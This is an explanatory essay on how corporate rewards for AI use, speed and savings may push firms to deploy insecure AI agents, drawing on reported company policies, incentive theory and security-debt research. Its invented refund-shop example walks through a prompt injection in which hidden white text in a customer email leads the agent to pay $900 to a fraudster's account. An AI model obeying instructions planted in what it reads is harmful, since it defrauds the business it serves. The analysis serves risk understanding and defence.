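# How company incentives shape the deployment of insecure AI agents

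## AI agents at work and what companies reward

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that acts through software tools as well as producing text. It may run code, send messages, change a customer's record or pay out money. In 2025 and 2026, many companies gave agents access to their code, data and internal communications. Many of them also began to reward staff for using AI and pressed them to work faster and at lower cost with it. These rewards may lead companies to deploy agents before anyone has properly checked them.

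A chatbot produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it, so a wrong answer does little harm until somebody acts on it. An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools it may use, and it writes a request to use one of them, for instance to look up an order. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request. The loop runs until the task is finished or a limit stops it, and nobody has to read the requests or results in between.

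The damage an agent can do by mistake depends heavily on its permissions, meaning the systems and data it may read, change or delete. A firm can also decide how often the agent must wait for a person's approval. Amazon told the press that Kiro, its agent for writing and changing software, by default "requests authorization before taking any action" (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). But an agent often works with the permissions of the employee who runs it, and Amazon blamed a December 2025 service interruption involving Kiro on an employee who had "broader permissions than expected". Firms also change their systems to suit agents. Meta moved its staff from Google Chat to Slack in 2026 because, its AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote in a memo, Slack was the strongest platform available for agents (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to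 Employees on Tokenmaxxing*).

### A refund agent, from idea to live use

In an invented example, an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month by email, and a team of clerks reads them. The head of customer service has promised the finance director to cut the cost of this work by a third within the year. This is a cost target, a saving in money or staff that managers expect an automation project to deliver. She asks for an agent that will read each email, look up the order, compare the complaint with the shop's refund policy and pay the customer. A product manager commits to releasing the agent before the holiday season. He has a launch metric, meaning that his annual review will credit him for a release by that date, whatever happens afterwards. The engineer who builds the agent has a usage target, a required or monitored amount of AI use, and writing the agent with an AI coding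 tool helps her meet it.

The engineer starts on test copies, with made-up orders and a dummy payment system that moves no money. To issue real refunds, the agent has to run in production, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. Moving it there can take only a new address for the payment system and a new credential, the digital key a program uses to log in. She submits the change as a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shop's software. The colleague can check whether the code does what she intended, but he can't tell from the code alone how the agent will behave, because that also depends on the model and on what customers write in their emails.

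The administrator of the payment system issues the agent's credential. He could take five minutes to copy the one the clerks already use, which can refund any sum to any account. A narrower credential, limited to refunds of up to $100 to the card that paid for the order, would take two weeks of work on the payment software. With the holiday season close, he copies the clerks' credential without knowing in detail how the agent handles email. The engineer, in turn, does not know in detail what that credential gives access to.

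A fraudster emails the shop about a broken lamp. Below the complaint, white text on a white background says that the shop's management has approved a $900 refund for this customer, to be paid to a new account. A clerk wouldn't see that text, but the agent reads it along with the rest of the email and the shop's own instructions, and a language model has no fully reliable way to tell which text carries authority. If the agent pays, the fraudster has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email or web page. Emails are free to send, so even if the attack fails nineteen times in twenty, a thousand emails would bring in $45,000 overnight. With the narrow credential, the same fifty successes would cost the shop at most $5,000, all of it returned to cards that had paid for real orders.

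Several people could have caught this. The colleague who reviewed the pull request could have asked which credential the agent would use, and the finance director could have asked for a cap on refunds. If anyone had told the shop's security engineer about the project, she could have spent a week sending the agent hostile emails. But perhaps none of them could have stopped the launch. Some firms require a sign-off, a named person's recorded approval, before deployment. At this shop, the security engineer can raise concerns in a comment, but the product manager can launch anyway.

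The result is an insecure deployment, which means putting an agent to work with access or autonomy whose risks nobody has tested or limited, and which nobody with the authority to do so has knowingly accepted. Suppose instead that the finance director had read a test report showing that one hostile email in twenty succeeds, and had approved the launch with the $100 cap in place. The agent would still lose money now and then, but the deployment would not be insecure, because someone with the authority to accept the risk had knowingly done so. Conversely, if the shop ran its agent on the clerks' credential for years without meeting a fraudster, the deployment would be insecure the whole time. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many deployments are insecure.

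The product manager lists the launch in his review, the head of customer service reports the hours saved, and the engineer mentions the agent when she applies for promotion. If the security engineer had won a two-week delay, she could have pointed only to a late project, because the fraud it prevented would never have happened. The example is built to make the incentives look bad. How closely real firms resemble the shop depends on what they actually reward.

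### Promotion and review criteria

Many employees with access to AI tools did not use them, which gave employers a practical reason to start scoring AI use. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders for a 2026 report. According to Barth's summary in *Google, Meta, Amazon* (2026), workers' access to AI tools had grown by 50% in a year, but fewer than 60% of those with access used them in their daily work.

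Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 workers, has one of the better-documented policies. In February 2026 it began collecting data on how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. It told associate directors and senior managers by email that promotion to leadership positions would require "regular adoption" of AI, and that use of its key tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" that summer. The Financial Times saw the email, and The Irish Times also ran its report, as *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries, in the division that handles US federal contracts and in certain joint ventures. Employees who use the tools too little can miss out on promotion, but no figure has been published for how many log-ins count as regular. Accenture confirmed the email to the broadcaster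 CNBC, according to HRD's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions*.

Log-in counts are a limited measure of how employees use AI. An employee can satisfy the count by logging in every Monday and asking for a summary of a document, without giving any AI system access to anything new. Karin Verspoor, dean of computing technologies at RMIT University in Australia, told Information Age that Accenture would do better to measure the tools' impact than their simple use. She was worried about wasted effort, which, judging by the log-in policy alone, is a more likely result than a security failure. By October Accenture was concerned about the cost and limited central funding of Anthropic's Claude to $29 a month per employee, as Tech Times UK's *Accenture Workers Face $29 Claude AI Funding Cap* (2026) reported.

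In late 2025, Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in 2026. Reviewers would assess how employees used AI to deliver results and whether they built tools that improved productivity. For the 2025 reviews, Meta promised to reward exceptional results achieved with AI but did not include individual usage figures, according to HR Grapevine's *‘Core priority’*, which drew on a memo obtained by Business Insider. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the memo and called AI use a well-known priority.

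In January 2026, Meta introduced a review system that sorts employees into four groups and sets a bonus multiplier for each (Fortune, 2026). The best performers could earn a bonus of 200% or more, according to an April article in Fortune (2026). Doing poorly on the AI criterion would presumably affect an employee's pay through the overall rating, since the accounts of the policy describe no separate penalty.

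Accounts differ on how far Meta judged engineers by how much they used AI. Barth, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Meta tracked how many lines of code its engineers produced with AI assistance. 龙 reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, that Meta's performance system also recorded engineers' token use among hundreds of other measures. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes and by which providers bill its use. In September 2026 Meta told engineers that it would not judge them by token counts. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, described this as a clarification and said that labels such as "AI Native" had never entered performance reviews. Some employees remember it differently, according to KIberblick's *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (2026). Both accounts could be true in a sense, because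 a number that managers can see may influence them even if no rule requires them to use it.

Google's position appears to have changed within a year. In 2025 a spokesperson denied that AI use counted in performance reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. In 2026 Google made AI use a factor in software engineers' reviews for the first time, according to Barth's summary of a Wall Street Journal account. Four staff members told Business Insider that managers then extended the expectation to sales, strategy and other non-technical teams, and told some of those employees that it would count in their reviews later in the year. People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI* relayed that report. It is unclear from these accounts how Google measures AI use or how a low score affects an employee.

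Microsoft's policy began in a single division. Julia Liuson, who oversees the developer tools teams, told managers in 2025 that AI use was "no longer optional" and should be part of their "holistic reflections" on each person's performance. At the time, Microsoft was only considering a formal metric for the following fiscal year, according to HR Grapevine (2025), which again drew on Business Insider. *Your AI Use Is a Performance Metric Now* (Rumage, 2026) reports that by March 2026 employees in the division had to quantify their AI use in their reviews. Neither account states a penalty for a low score, and managers decide how to judge it.

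Niale Cleobury, global AI workforce lead at the Big Four accounting firm KPMG, told Bloomberg that the firm would assess staff in their 2026 reviews on how well they had met its AI objectives. KPMG was already tracking their AI use through data from tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025). Cleobury said the responsibility ran from the leadership "all the way down to our juniors", which is a much wider group than Accenture's candidates for leadership. The reported consequence is a mark in the annual review, with no fixed loss of pay or rank.

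### Usage targets

A usage target leaves a manager much less room for judgment than a review criterion does. Amazon's leadership set a goal that 80% of its developers use AI every week and tracked adoption closely, in a push centred on Kiro. Engadget reported the figure, citing the Financial Times. Amazon's long published reply to the Financial Times story disputed its account of the outage but did not mention the goal. The goal applies to the developer workforce as a whole, so it does not by itself specify how much any one developer should use AI or what happens to those who don't.

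The consequences for individual employees are less clear. In February 2026 The Information reported that Amazon managers used an internal system called Clarity to see which AI tools each employee used and how often, and that the company considered AI use in personnel evaluations, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*. By May Amazon had told employees that their token consumption would not affect their reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers watched it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. The two reports may describe different measures, since an employee can use a tool every day and consume few tokens. The policy may also have changed between the reports.

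Amazon also had a commercial interest in the target, because it sells Kiro to other companies. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November 2025 memo in which Amazon told engineers that it did not plan to support more third-party AI development tools and that it used their feedback to improve its own products. Amazon later let them use rival tools, but a spokesperson said at that point that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and gave a figure of 83% of engineers, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. The engineers whose use Amazon was counting were therefore also helping to develop a product for sale. This gave developers a reason besides the target to try Kiro on tasks they thought it wasn't ready for.

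KPMG's US advisory division, which has roughly 10,000 staff, also set an AI usage goal of 75% for many of them and gave them a dashboard comparing their use with their peers'. Some complained that it tracked them inaccurately, according to Outlook Business, citing Business Insider. A large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to each submit at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied this mandate and the padding of query counts that followed. In the technology industry, such padding, in which people run AI on needless tasks to raise their measured use, is called tokenmaxxing.

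There is a sensible case for such targets. The software research group DORA dislikes the contest to burn tokens but grants that "teams cannot achieve impact without baseline adoption", and that counting use is one way to get hesitant developers started. The security risk depends on the kind of use a target encourages. The medical-device company counted questions to an assistant that is closer to a chatbot than to the refund agent, while Amazon counted use of a tool that can change live systems. A weekly usage rate would not distinguish an extra query to an assistant, which wastes a minute, from an extra task for an agent with access to production, which may do real damage.

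### Launch metrics

There is little evidence on launch metrics. None of the policies above, as reported, pays a team for releasing an agent by a certain date. This is only weak evidence that such rewards are rare, because launch dates are normally part of a team's internal plan and journalists have been much more interested in company-wide memos about AI use.

In the nearest documented cases, companies reward employees for building something that colleagues then adopt. Meta's criterion covers employees who build tools that raise productivity. Entrepreneur reported that a Google sales employee told Business Insider that reviews still depended mainly on sales numbers, but that the company rewarded people who used AI to develop new workflows "that others can use effectively". Conductor, a digital marketing firm of about 300 people, scores employees' AI competence from one to five and reserves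 the top scores for those who create AI-powered workflows that improve their colleagues' results, according to Barth. Its chief executive, Seth Besmertnik, described the approach to the Wall Street Journal as "carrots and sticks".

These rewards are closer to the refund agent case than log-in counts are, because employees earn them by giving other people something to use, which may well be an agent with access to shared data. Google's and Conductor's versions also require the workflow to be useful, so they don't reward launches alone. But a useful workflow can still be insecure, like the refund agent, which was useful to every honest customer.

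It has also become easier for a single employee to launch such a tool. Amazon says on its corporate site that non-technical employees no longer need a technical team, and a place on its schedule, to build something. The company counts this as a gain in speed for everyone, which it probably is. But working with a technical team also meant that an engineer would look at the design, so a firm that removes this step has to make sure somebody does so at another stage.

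### Cost targets

Since 2025, Ring, Amazon's home-security company, and three sister businesses, Blink, Key and Sidewalk, have required every promotion application to explain how the applicant uses AI. Managers must also show how AI helps them accomplish "more with less" while their headcount stays the same, according to *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026). Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, defended the policy as a reward for "innovative thinking". Managers who cannot show such a gain implicitly have a weaker case for promotion. Managers could meet the requirement with better templates and shorter meetings, but the quickest way may be to give an agent work that a person used to check.

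Reuters reported in August 2026 that Meta had a much larger plan, to cut up to 60% of the workforce in certain areas and replace those people with AI. According to Pearl's summary of the report, the plan never went ahead because of bugs in the software that was to take over their work. Meta did not answer Pearl's questions about it. The case suggests that a cost target does not always override everything else, since the defects stopped the project even though the target was very large. But those defects kept the software from doing the job. An agent can do its job well and still be open to prompt injection, and then the people waiting for the savings have a less obvious reason to stop.

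Ring and Meta are only two companies, and neither account connects a savings target with an agent that went live without being checked. Budgets for automation projects are rarely made public, so how common such targets are is largely guesswork.

### Security in the criteria

None of the criteria described above mentions security. Accenture counts log-ins, and KPMG marks staff against AI objectives that it has not detailed publicly. Meta's September 2026 guidance to its engineers has the fullest list. It told managers to consider the quality of the output, the speed of work, and the complexity and scope of the problems an engineer takes on, according to 龙's report in Wallstreetcn. A manager could count security as part of quality, but speed is listed as a separate criterion. AI agents now assist with 93% of code changes at Meta.

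This absence is limited evidence, because few of these firms published their criteria. Reporters quoted only a few lines from the memos they obtained, and the full documents may include a security measure that the reporters left out. Firms also tend to handle security through rules instead of rewards. After the December 2025 interruption, for example, Amazon required a colleague's review for access to production. Such a rule can protect customers even if no one earns a bonus for following it, as long as people still follow it when they are under pressure to deliver.

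### Three views of the connection

Observers who agree on these facts draw different conclusions. Some think rewards for use, speed and savings cause insecure deployments, because they pull time and attention away from checks that earn nobody any credit. Others think companies are right to press their staff to adopt AI, and that the failures are ordinary control errors, such as an employee having too many permissions, which would cause trouble with any powerful tool. Still others blame agents and safeguards that are still immature, and think a firm with no usage targets would have much the same failures once it gave an agent real access.

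## First view: rewards for speed take effort away from security

People who think that the rewards cause insecure deployments start from the claim that employees do more of the work that is rewarded and less of the work that isn't. The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this claim its best-known form in a 1975 article about organizations that reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates the examples, and one of them is a lot like the refund agent.

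A large insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint, but customers usually didn't complain when they received too much. Clerks often couldn't tell from the physician's statement which of two operations had taken place. Writing to ask would have taken time, and the company also tracked the share of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" A shop that judged its refund agent by speed and complaints would make the same mistake, since a fraudster who receives $900 won't complain.

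Kerr also lists common follies of management, including one in which managers hope for a commitment to quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". He thinks such systems arise partly because managers like simple numbers, and partly because some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. But he allows that the people who set the rewards may be getting what they really want. If a company's leaders praise security but reward speed, perhaps they value speed more.

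Kerr's article is mostly a collection of anecdotes, and it is easy to find anecdotes for nearly any claim about management. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can then be wise. A firm might sensibly reward speed if its rules already took care of security. We need a more exact argument to say when rewarding speed does harm.

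### A model with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who may therefore neglect encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing. Their model allows any number of tasks, but two are enough to show how it works.

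Suppose that the engineer at the refund shop divides her effort between delivery, e1, and security, e2. Effort has a personal cost to her, in tiredness and lost evenings:

cost = ½(e1² + e2²) + g·e1·e2

Because of the squares, each extra hour on a task is harder than the one before. The last term sets how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. When g is above zero, an hour of security work is harder for her if she has already spent a long day on delivery. There is no such effect when g is zero.

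The shop rewards delivery at a rate b for each unit of effort, through her bonus, her review or plain praise. Nobody measures security, so her only reward for it is professional pride, which is worth m per unit to her. She picks the two efforts that make b·e1 + m·e2, minus the cost, as large as possible. To do this, she adds effort to each task until the next small amount would cost her as much as it brings in. For delivery that happens when b = e1 + g·e2, and for security when m = e2 + g·e1. Solving the two equations together gives:

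e1 = (b − g·m) / (1 − g²)

e2 = (m − g·b) / (1 − g²)

The reward for delivery, b, has a minus sign in the formula for security effort, e2, so raising b lowers e2 whenever the tasks compete. Suppose g is 0.5, m is 0.6 and b is 0.8. Her delivery effort is then 0.67 and her security effort is 0.27. If the shop raises b to 1.2, her delivery effort rises to 1.2 and her security effort falls to zero. She takes as much pride in security as before, but she is now so busy with delivery that even the first bit of security work would add 0.6 per unit to her burden, which cancels the 0.6 per unit she gains from pride.

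Her total effort has risen from 0.93 to 1.2, so a manager who watched how hard she worked would see only an improvement. The numbers are invented, and security work rarely falls to zero in practice, but the direction of the change is the same for any g between zero and one.

### Why weak incentives can be best

In this model, the shop can protect security by paying less for delivery. Suppose a unit of delivery effort is worth 1.2 to the shop and a unit of security effort is worth 1. If delivery were the whole job, the shop should pay 1.2 per unit. But with g at 0.5, each extra unit of delivery effort that a higher reward produces removes half a unit of security effort. The best rate for the shop and the engineer combined is therefore 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. If security were worth 1.6, the best rate would be 0.4.

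This is a special case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, which also lowers the rate to allow for risk. A noisy measure makes the engineer's pay depend partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate her for that risk. They find that, in general, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a more radical result for jobs in which only the total amount of work tires the worker, however she divides it. This corresponds to a g of 1. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then draws all her effort to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. She still does some work, because they assume that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks. Home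 remodeling is one of their examples. Delays are common and make homeowners miserable, yet few contracts include a bonus for finishing on time, because a contractor with such a bonus would skimp on care and attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily measure.

Few software companies are in that extreme position, because delivery and security are rarely perfect substitutes and a slightly insecure product is rarely worthless. For most firms, the theory therefore supports reducing rewards for delivery, not eliminating them.

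Some evidence from the fast-food industry fits this view. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee also owns the future value of the restaurant and won't ruin it to raise this month's sales, whereas a hired manager might. An engineer who launches an agent and then moves to another team is in the same position as the hired manager.

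An employer can also split the job between two workers. In another model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give one worker the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other worker the remaining tasks and weak incentives. This supports having a separate security team. They caution that speed and quality can't always be separated, because a fast worker can always take less care. The refund shop had already split the work, but its security engineer could not delay the launch, so the split protected her effort without making the agent safer.

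### The capability trap

The engineer in the two-task model makes one choice and sticks to it. In practice, skipping security work this month can make a team's next month harder. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT studied this kind of delayed effect in over a dozen companies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001), they call the result the capability trap.

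Output depends on the hours people work and the capability of the process they work with. Capability takes time to improve and slowly declines without upkeep. When output falls short of a target, managers press people to work more. Workers first give up breaks and evenings. After that, they can find more time only by cutting maintenance, training and work on the causes of defects. Output then rises straight away, because a machine doesn't usually break down the day after a missed service. When it breaks down some months later, output falls below the target again, the pressure increases, and people cut maintenance further to catch up.

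Managers seldom notice the loop, partly because pressure seems to work at first. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a factory that needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Workers find two of these hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and the other four by skipping maintenance and training. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude that people had been slacking, which overstates the effect of their pressure by a factor of three. When output falls months later, they blame the workers again and press harder. Workers also hide the shortcuts, and engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

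The trap also affects who gets promoted. Companies that go from crisis to crisis reward people who rescue late projects, and over time those people become the senior managers. An engineer at a car company told the researchers that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened". The security engineer at the refund shop also got no credit for preventing problems.

Repenning and Sterman's most detailed evidence is in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), which draws on 64 interviews with 56 people at a division of a US carmaker. It compares two improvement programs led by the same executive. One cut the average time to manufacture a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The other, a redesign of product development, missed most of its goals. The first program's success shows that the trap can be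 avoided, at least in manufacturing. The researchers chose the two programs because their results were so different, and they interviewed people after the programs had ended, when everyone knew the results.

For an AI agent, maintenance means work such as narrowing credentials, removing old ones and testing the agent against hostile messages. Skipping some of this work will have the same effect as it does in a factory. The team launches sooner but loses time later, when nobody knows what the agent can access and each change risks breaking something. But a badly maintained machine produces less, while an insecure agent may work at full speed for years until someone attacks it. The trap could therefore be worse for security, because managers don't see the drop in output that might have warned them.

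### Why disaster comes only occasionally

Neglecting upkeep presumably doesn't always end badly, since companies still do it. In *Making the Numbers?*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) tried to explain why so many firms sacrifice the long term without obvious harm. They cite one study in which 78% of the managers surveyed admitted to giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and others in which investors rewarded firms for doing so.

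Their simulation models a firm whose capability grows when staff invest effort in it and otherwise wears away. When revenue drops, managers move effort from building capability to generating revenue. If managers respond strongly enough, the model has a tipping threshold. Above the threshold, capability recovers after a bad period, and the cuts have smoothed revenue with almost no long-run harm. Below it, weak capability holds revenue down, managers cut investment again, and the firm slides toward failure. In one pair of runs, the same firm recovers from a 25% shock to revenue but collapses after a 30% shock.

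Rahmandad and colleagues describe what a young manager would learn in such a firm. In her first downturn she cuts travel and training, meets her targets and earns praise. In the next one she cuts maintenance or research, and that works too. She cannot tell from this experience where the threshold is. She may also imitate the wrong people. When the researchers simulated many firms in a volatile market, those that had cut hard and survived were disproportionately those that had been lucky enough to have a run of good years. All this comes from a model with no company data, so it shows that rare disasters are compatible with constant neglect, but not how often neglect causes them.

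A breach can be rare without any threshold. In an invented example, a manager approves an agent that has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, then moves to another job after two years. The chance that she sees no breach is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, so about 24 of 25 managers like her would leave with no reason to regret the launch. If the company keeps the agent for twenty years and changes nothing, the chance of at least one breach is about a third. If it runs fifty such agents, it should expect roughly one breach a year. The company could therefore learn about the risk from its own record in a way that no single manager could, provided that somebody collects the record.

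The example depends heavily on the 2% figure. An agent that reads email from strangers and can pay out money might attract an attack within weeks, and then the manager would still be in her job to deal with it. So the argument applies best to agents that attackers can't easily reach or haven't yet noticed.

### Normalization of deviance

Even people who stay for many years can draw the wrong conclusion from a record with no serious incidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, though the design did not allow for such damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and all seven crew members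 died. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to AI, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length. Rehberger observes that companies increasingly let the output of language models trigger actions with real consequences, although the models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Because this usually goes well, companies become less careful or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". He thinks they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison, a programmer who had long worried about this, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it does serious economic harm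 that makes headlines.

Rehberger describes a tendency and doesn't count how many firms have reduced their checks. Some may be right to reduce them. After a thousand correct refunds, the shop has good evidence that its agent handles honest customers well, and it could reasonably stop reviewing their refunds one by one. But it has learned almost nothing about how the agent handles fraudsters, unless some of the thousand emails came from them. A record of safe operation is much better evidence that accidents are rare than that attacks will fail, because attackers choose what the agent reads.

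Vaughan's account supports the first view only in part, because she did not find managers who knowingly broke the rules to meet a launch date. Pressure to launch was so much a part of how people at NASA worked that they could follow the procedures and still reach the wrong decision. If the same is true of companies that deploy agents, taking away a bonus won't quickly undo the habits it helped to form.

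### Conditions under which the argument fails

The two-task model assumes that nobody can measure security. If the shop could measure security effort, it would reward it. With g at 0.5, a reward of 0.2 per unit of security effort would offset the rise in b from 0.8 to 1.2 and keep security effort at 0.27. Some security work is easy to count. A company can check what share of its agents run on narrow credentials, or how many hostile test emails succeed. It is much harder to measure whether anyone thought of hiding instructions in white text before a fraudster did. Rewarding the countable work may then draw effort away from the rest, and employees can inflate a count, as they did with queries at the medical-device company. A partial measure therefore helps most when it covers the most important security work.

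The argument also requires that delivery and security compete. If the same work serves both, g is negative, and a stronger reward for delivery improves security. Automated tests, for example, can catch both ordinary bugs and security flaws. With g at −0.5, raising b from 0.8 to 1.2 increases security effort from 1.33 to 1.6. At the refund shop, the two competed because the safer credential took much longer to set up. If the payment software had offered capped credentials from the start, the administrator could have chosen the safe option without delay. How strongly the tasks compete therefore depends a good deal on a company's tools, and neither Holmstrom and Milgrom nor Repenning and Sterman tried to measure this for software security. Interviews with developers who have postponed security work provide more direct evidence.

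AI itself might reduce the competition between speed and security by saving time that developers could spend on security. Repenning and Sterman give some reason to doubt this. In the successful programs they studied, leaders often reserved the time people saved for further improvement. More commonly, companies under cost and schedule pressure cut staff or raised targets, which eliminated the spare time.

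Finally, the manager with the 2% risk may care about security if a breach would ruin her career. Suppose that careful work would halve the yearly risk to 1%. Over her two years, the chance of a breach would fall from about 4% to 2%. For this reason alone to justify the work, the penalty for a breach would have to be about fifty times as bad for her as doing the work. Losing her job might be that bad compared with a two-week delay, but a poor review wouldn't be. The company would also have to trace the breach back to her decision after she had left the team. Managers tend to blame whoever was nearest to the failure, which at the refund shop would be the administrator who copied the credential. Harsh penalties can also lead people to hide problems. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers feared retribution and had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also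 have the solution".

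## Research on security debt: why security work is postponed

The two-task model gives a reason why a busy engineer might neglect security, but it doesn't show how often developers do so or why they think they do. Researchers have asked developers about this in interviews and surveys, often as part of research on security debt. Security debt means known or avoidable security weaknesses that a company leaves in place to save time now, but that lead to repairs or breaches later.

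### From technical debt to security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut in its code is, in effect, borrowing time, because it delivers sooner but needs longer to change the code later. *Security Debt in Practice* (Kruke, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, traces how other researchers refined the metaphor. They distinguish the principal, which is the cost of removing the shortcut, from the interest, which is the extra cost the team bears for as long as the shortcut remains. The comparison with money also made it easier to explain to managers what poor software would cost them.

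Researchers began defining security debt in about 2016. Rindell and colleagues described it in 2019 as "a technical debt containing a security risk", and Martinez and colleagues added in 2021 that a team can take it on intentionally or unintentionally. Kruke interviewed 26 practitioners at one company, most of them software architects, and used their answers to define security debt as any design or implementation choice that prevents, or could prevent, a system from reaching its security goal.

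The security goal can change as better technology becomes available. Several of the architects mentioned TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Version 1.2 did not expose them to attack, but once version 1.3 came out, staying on 1.2 meant having less security than they could have had. Kruke also excludes any weakness with no known remedy from security debt, since nobody has put off fixing it. The architects used the term less strictly, and nine of the 26 saw no difference between security debt and vulnerabilities.

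Under Kruke's exclusion, the refund agent's tendency to follow hidden instructions is a vulnerability but not a debt, because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. The clerks' credential is a debt, because the shop could have replaced it with a narrower one in two weeks.

Security debt seems to be common in ordinary software. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, reported in 2024 that it affected 42% of applications and 71% of organizations. Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025) cite these figures in *Security Debt in Practice*, which has the same title as Kruke's study.

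### Principal and interest on a broad credential

At the refund shop, the principal is the two weeks of work on the payment software needed to create the capped credential. Part of the interest is the daily nuisance of a payment log that may not show whether the agent or a clerk made a given refund, because the agent uses the clerks' credential. A software engineer told Boufaied and colleagues about the same problem with a shared support account, where nobody could tell which team member had done what or where an attack had come from.

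Most of the interest is the risk of fraud. With the broad credential, the thousand hostile emails would cost the shop at least $40,000 more than with the narrow one. If there is a 5% chance of such an attack each month, the expected interest is about $2,000 a month. If launching two weeks early saves $5,000 in clerks' wages, the shop must replace the credential within two and a half months to gain from the debt on average.

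Most of the interest on security debt comes all at once or not at all, unlike the monthly interest on a bank loan. After a year with the broad credential, the shop's expected loss is about $24,000, but there is a 54% chance that nobody has attacked. If nobody has, its managers could easily conclude that the debt cost them nothing.

The principal of a security debt, meaning the work needed to fix the problem, can also grow. If other programs start to use the same credential, restricting its permissions will take longer and may stop something from working. One developer told Boufaied and colleagues that stricter controls had accidentally made parts of a system unreachable. The risk of breaking something is a legitimate reason to leave a credential alone, and it increases over time as more programs depend on the credential.

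### Debt taken knowingly and debt nobody noticed

The software writer Martin Fowler pointed out in 2009 that a team can take on technical debt deliberately or inadvertently, and that either can be prudent or reckless. A practitioner in Kruke's study described a prudent, deliberate case, in which the team kept an old encryption method because the risk that someone would break it seemed smaller than the risk of creating bugs while replacing it. Another said that security debt sometimes came from ignorance and sometimes from shortcuts the team took "just to be able to deliver faster".

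Not everyone at the company accepted that trade. One respondent said the team took shortcuts with ordinary technical debt but never knowingly with security. Others agreed that security debt had priority over other technical debt. This is some evidence that security does not always come last, but it only compares security with other technical debt, which competes for a team's time much less than new features do.

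The refund shop's debt is hard to classify. The administrator knew about the credential and the engineer knew about the email. Together they had all the facts, but neither alone could see how large the debt was. Pressure can contribute to such debt by leading someone to skip a fix, or by leading two people to skip the conversation that would have shown them they needed one.

Interviews probably understate security debt, because people can only describe weaknesses they know about. Eight of the 22 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed reported no significant long-standing security problems in their projects, and most of those eight held neither senior nor security jobs. Security specialists and senior staff reported such problems more often. They may work on less secure systems, but it seems at least as likely that they are better at finding the problems.

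### Deadlines in interviews and surveys

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners in ten countries, for about 35 minutes each, and asked what causes security debt. Twelve named time constraints. Eleven named poor or missing security requirements, meaning nobody had properly set out what protection the software needed. None blamed a lack of tools, which earlier research had often listed as a cause.

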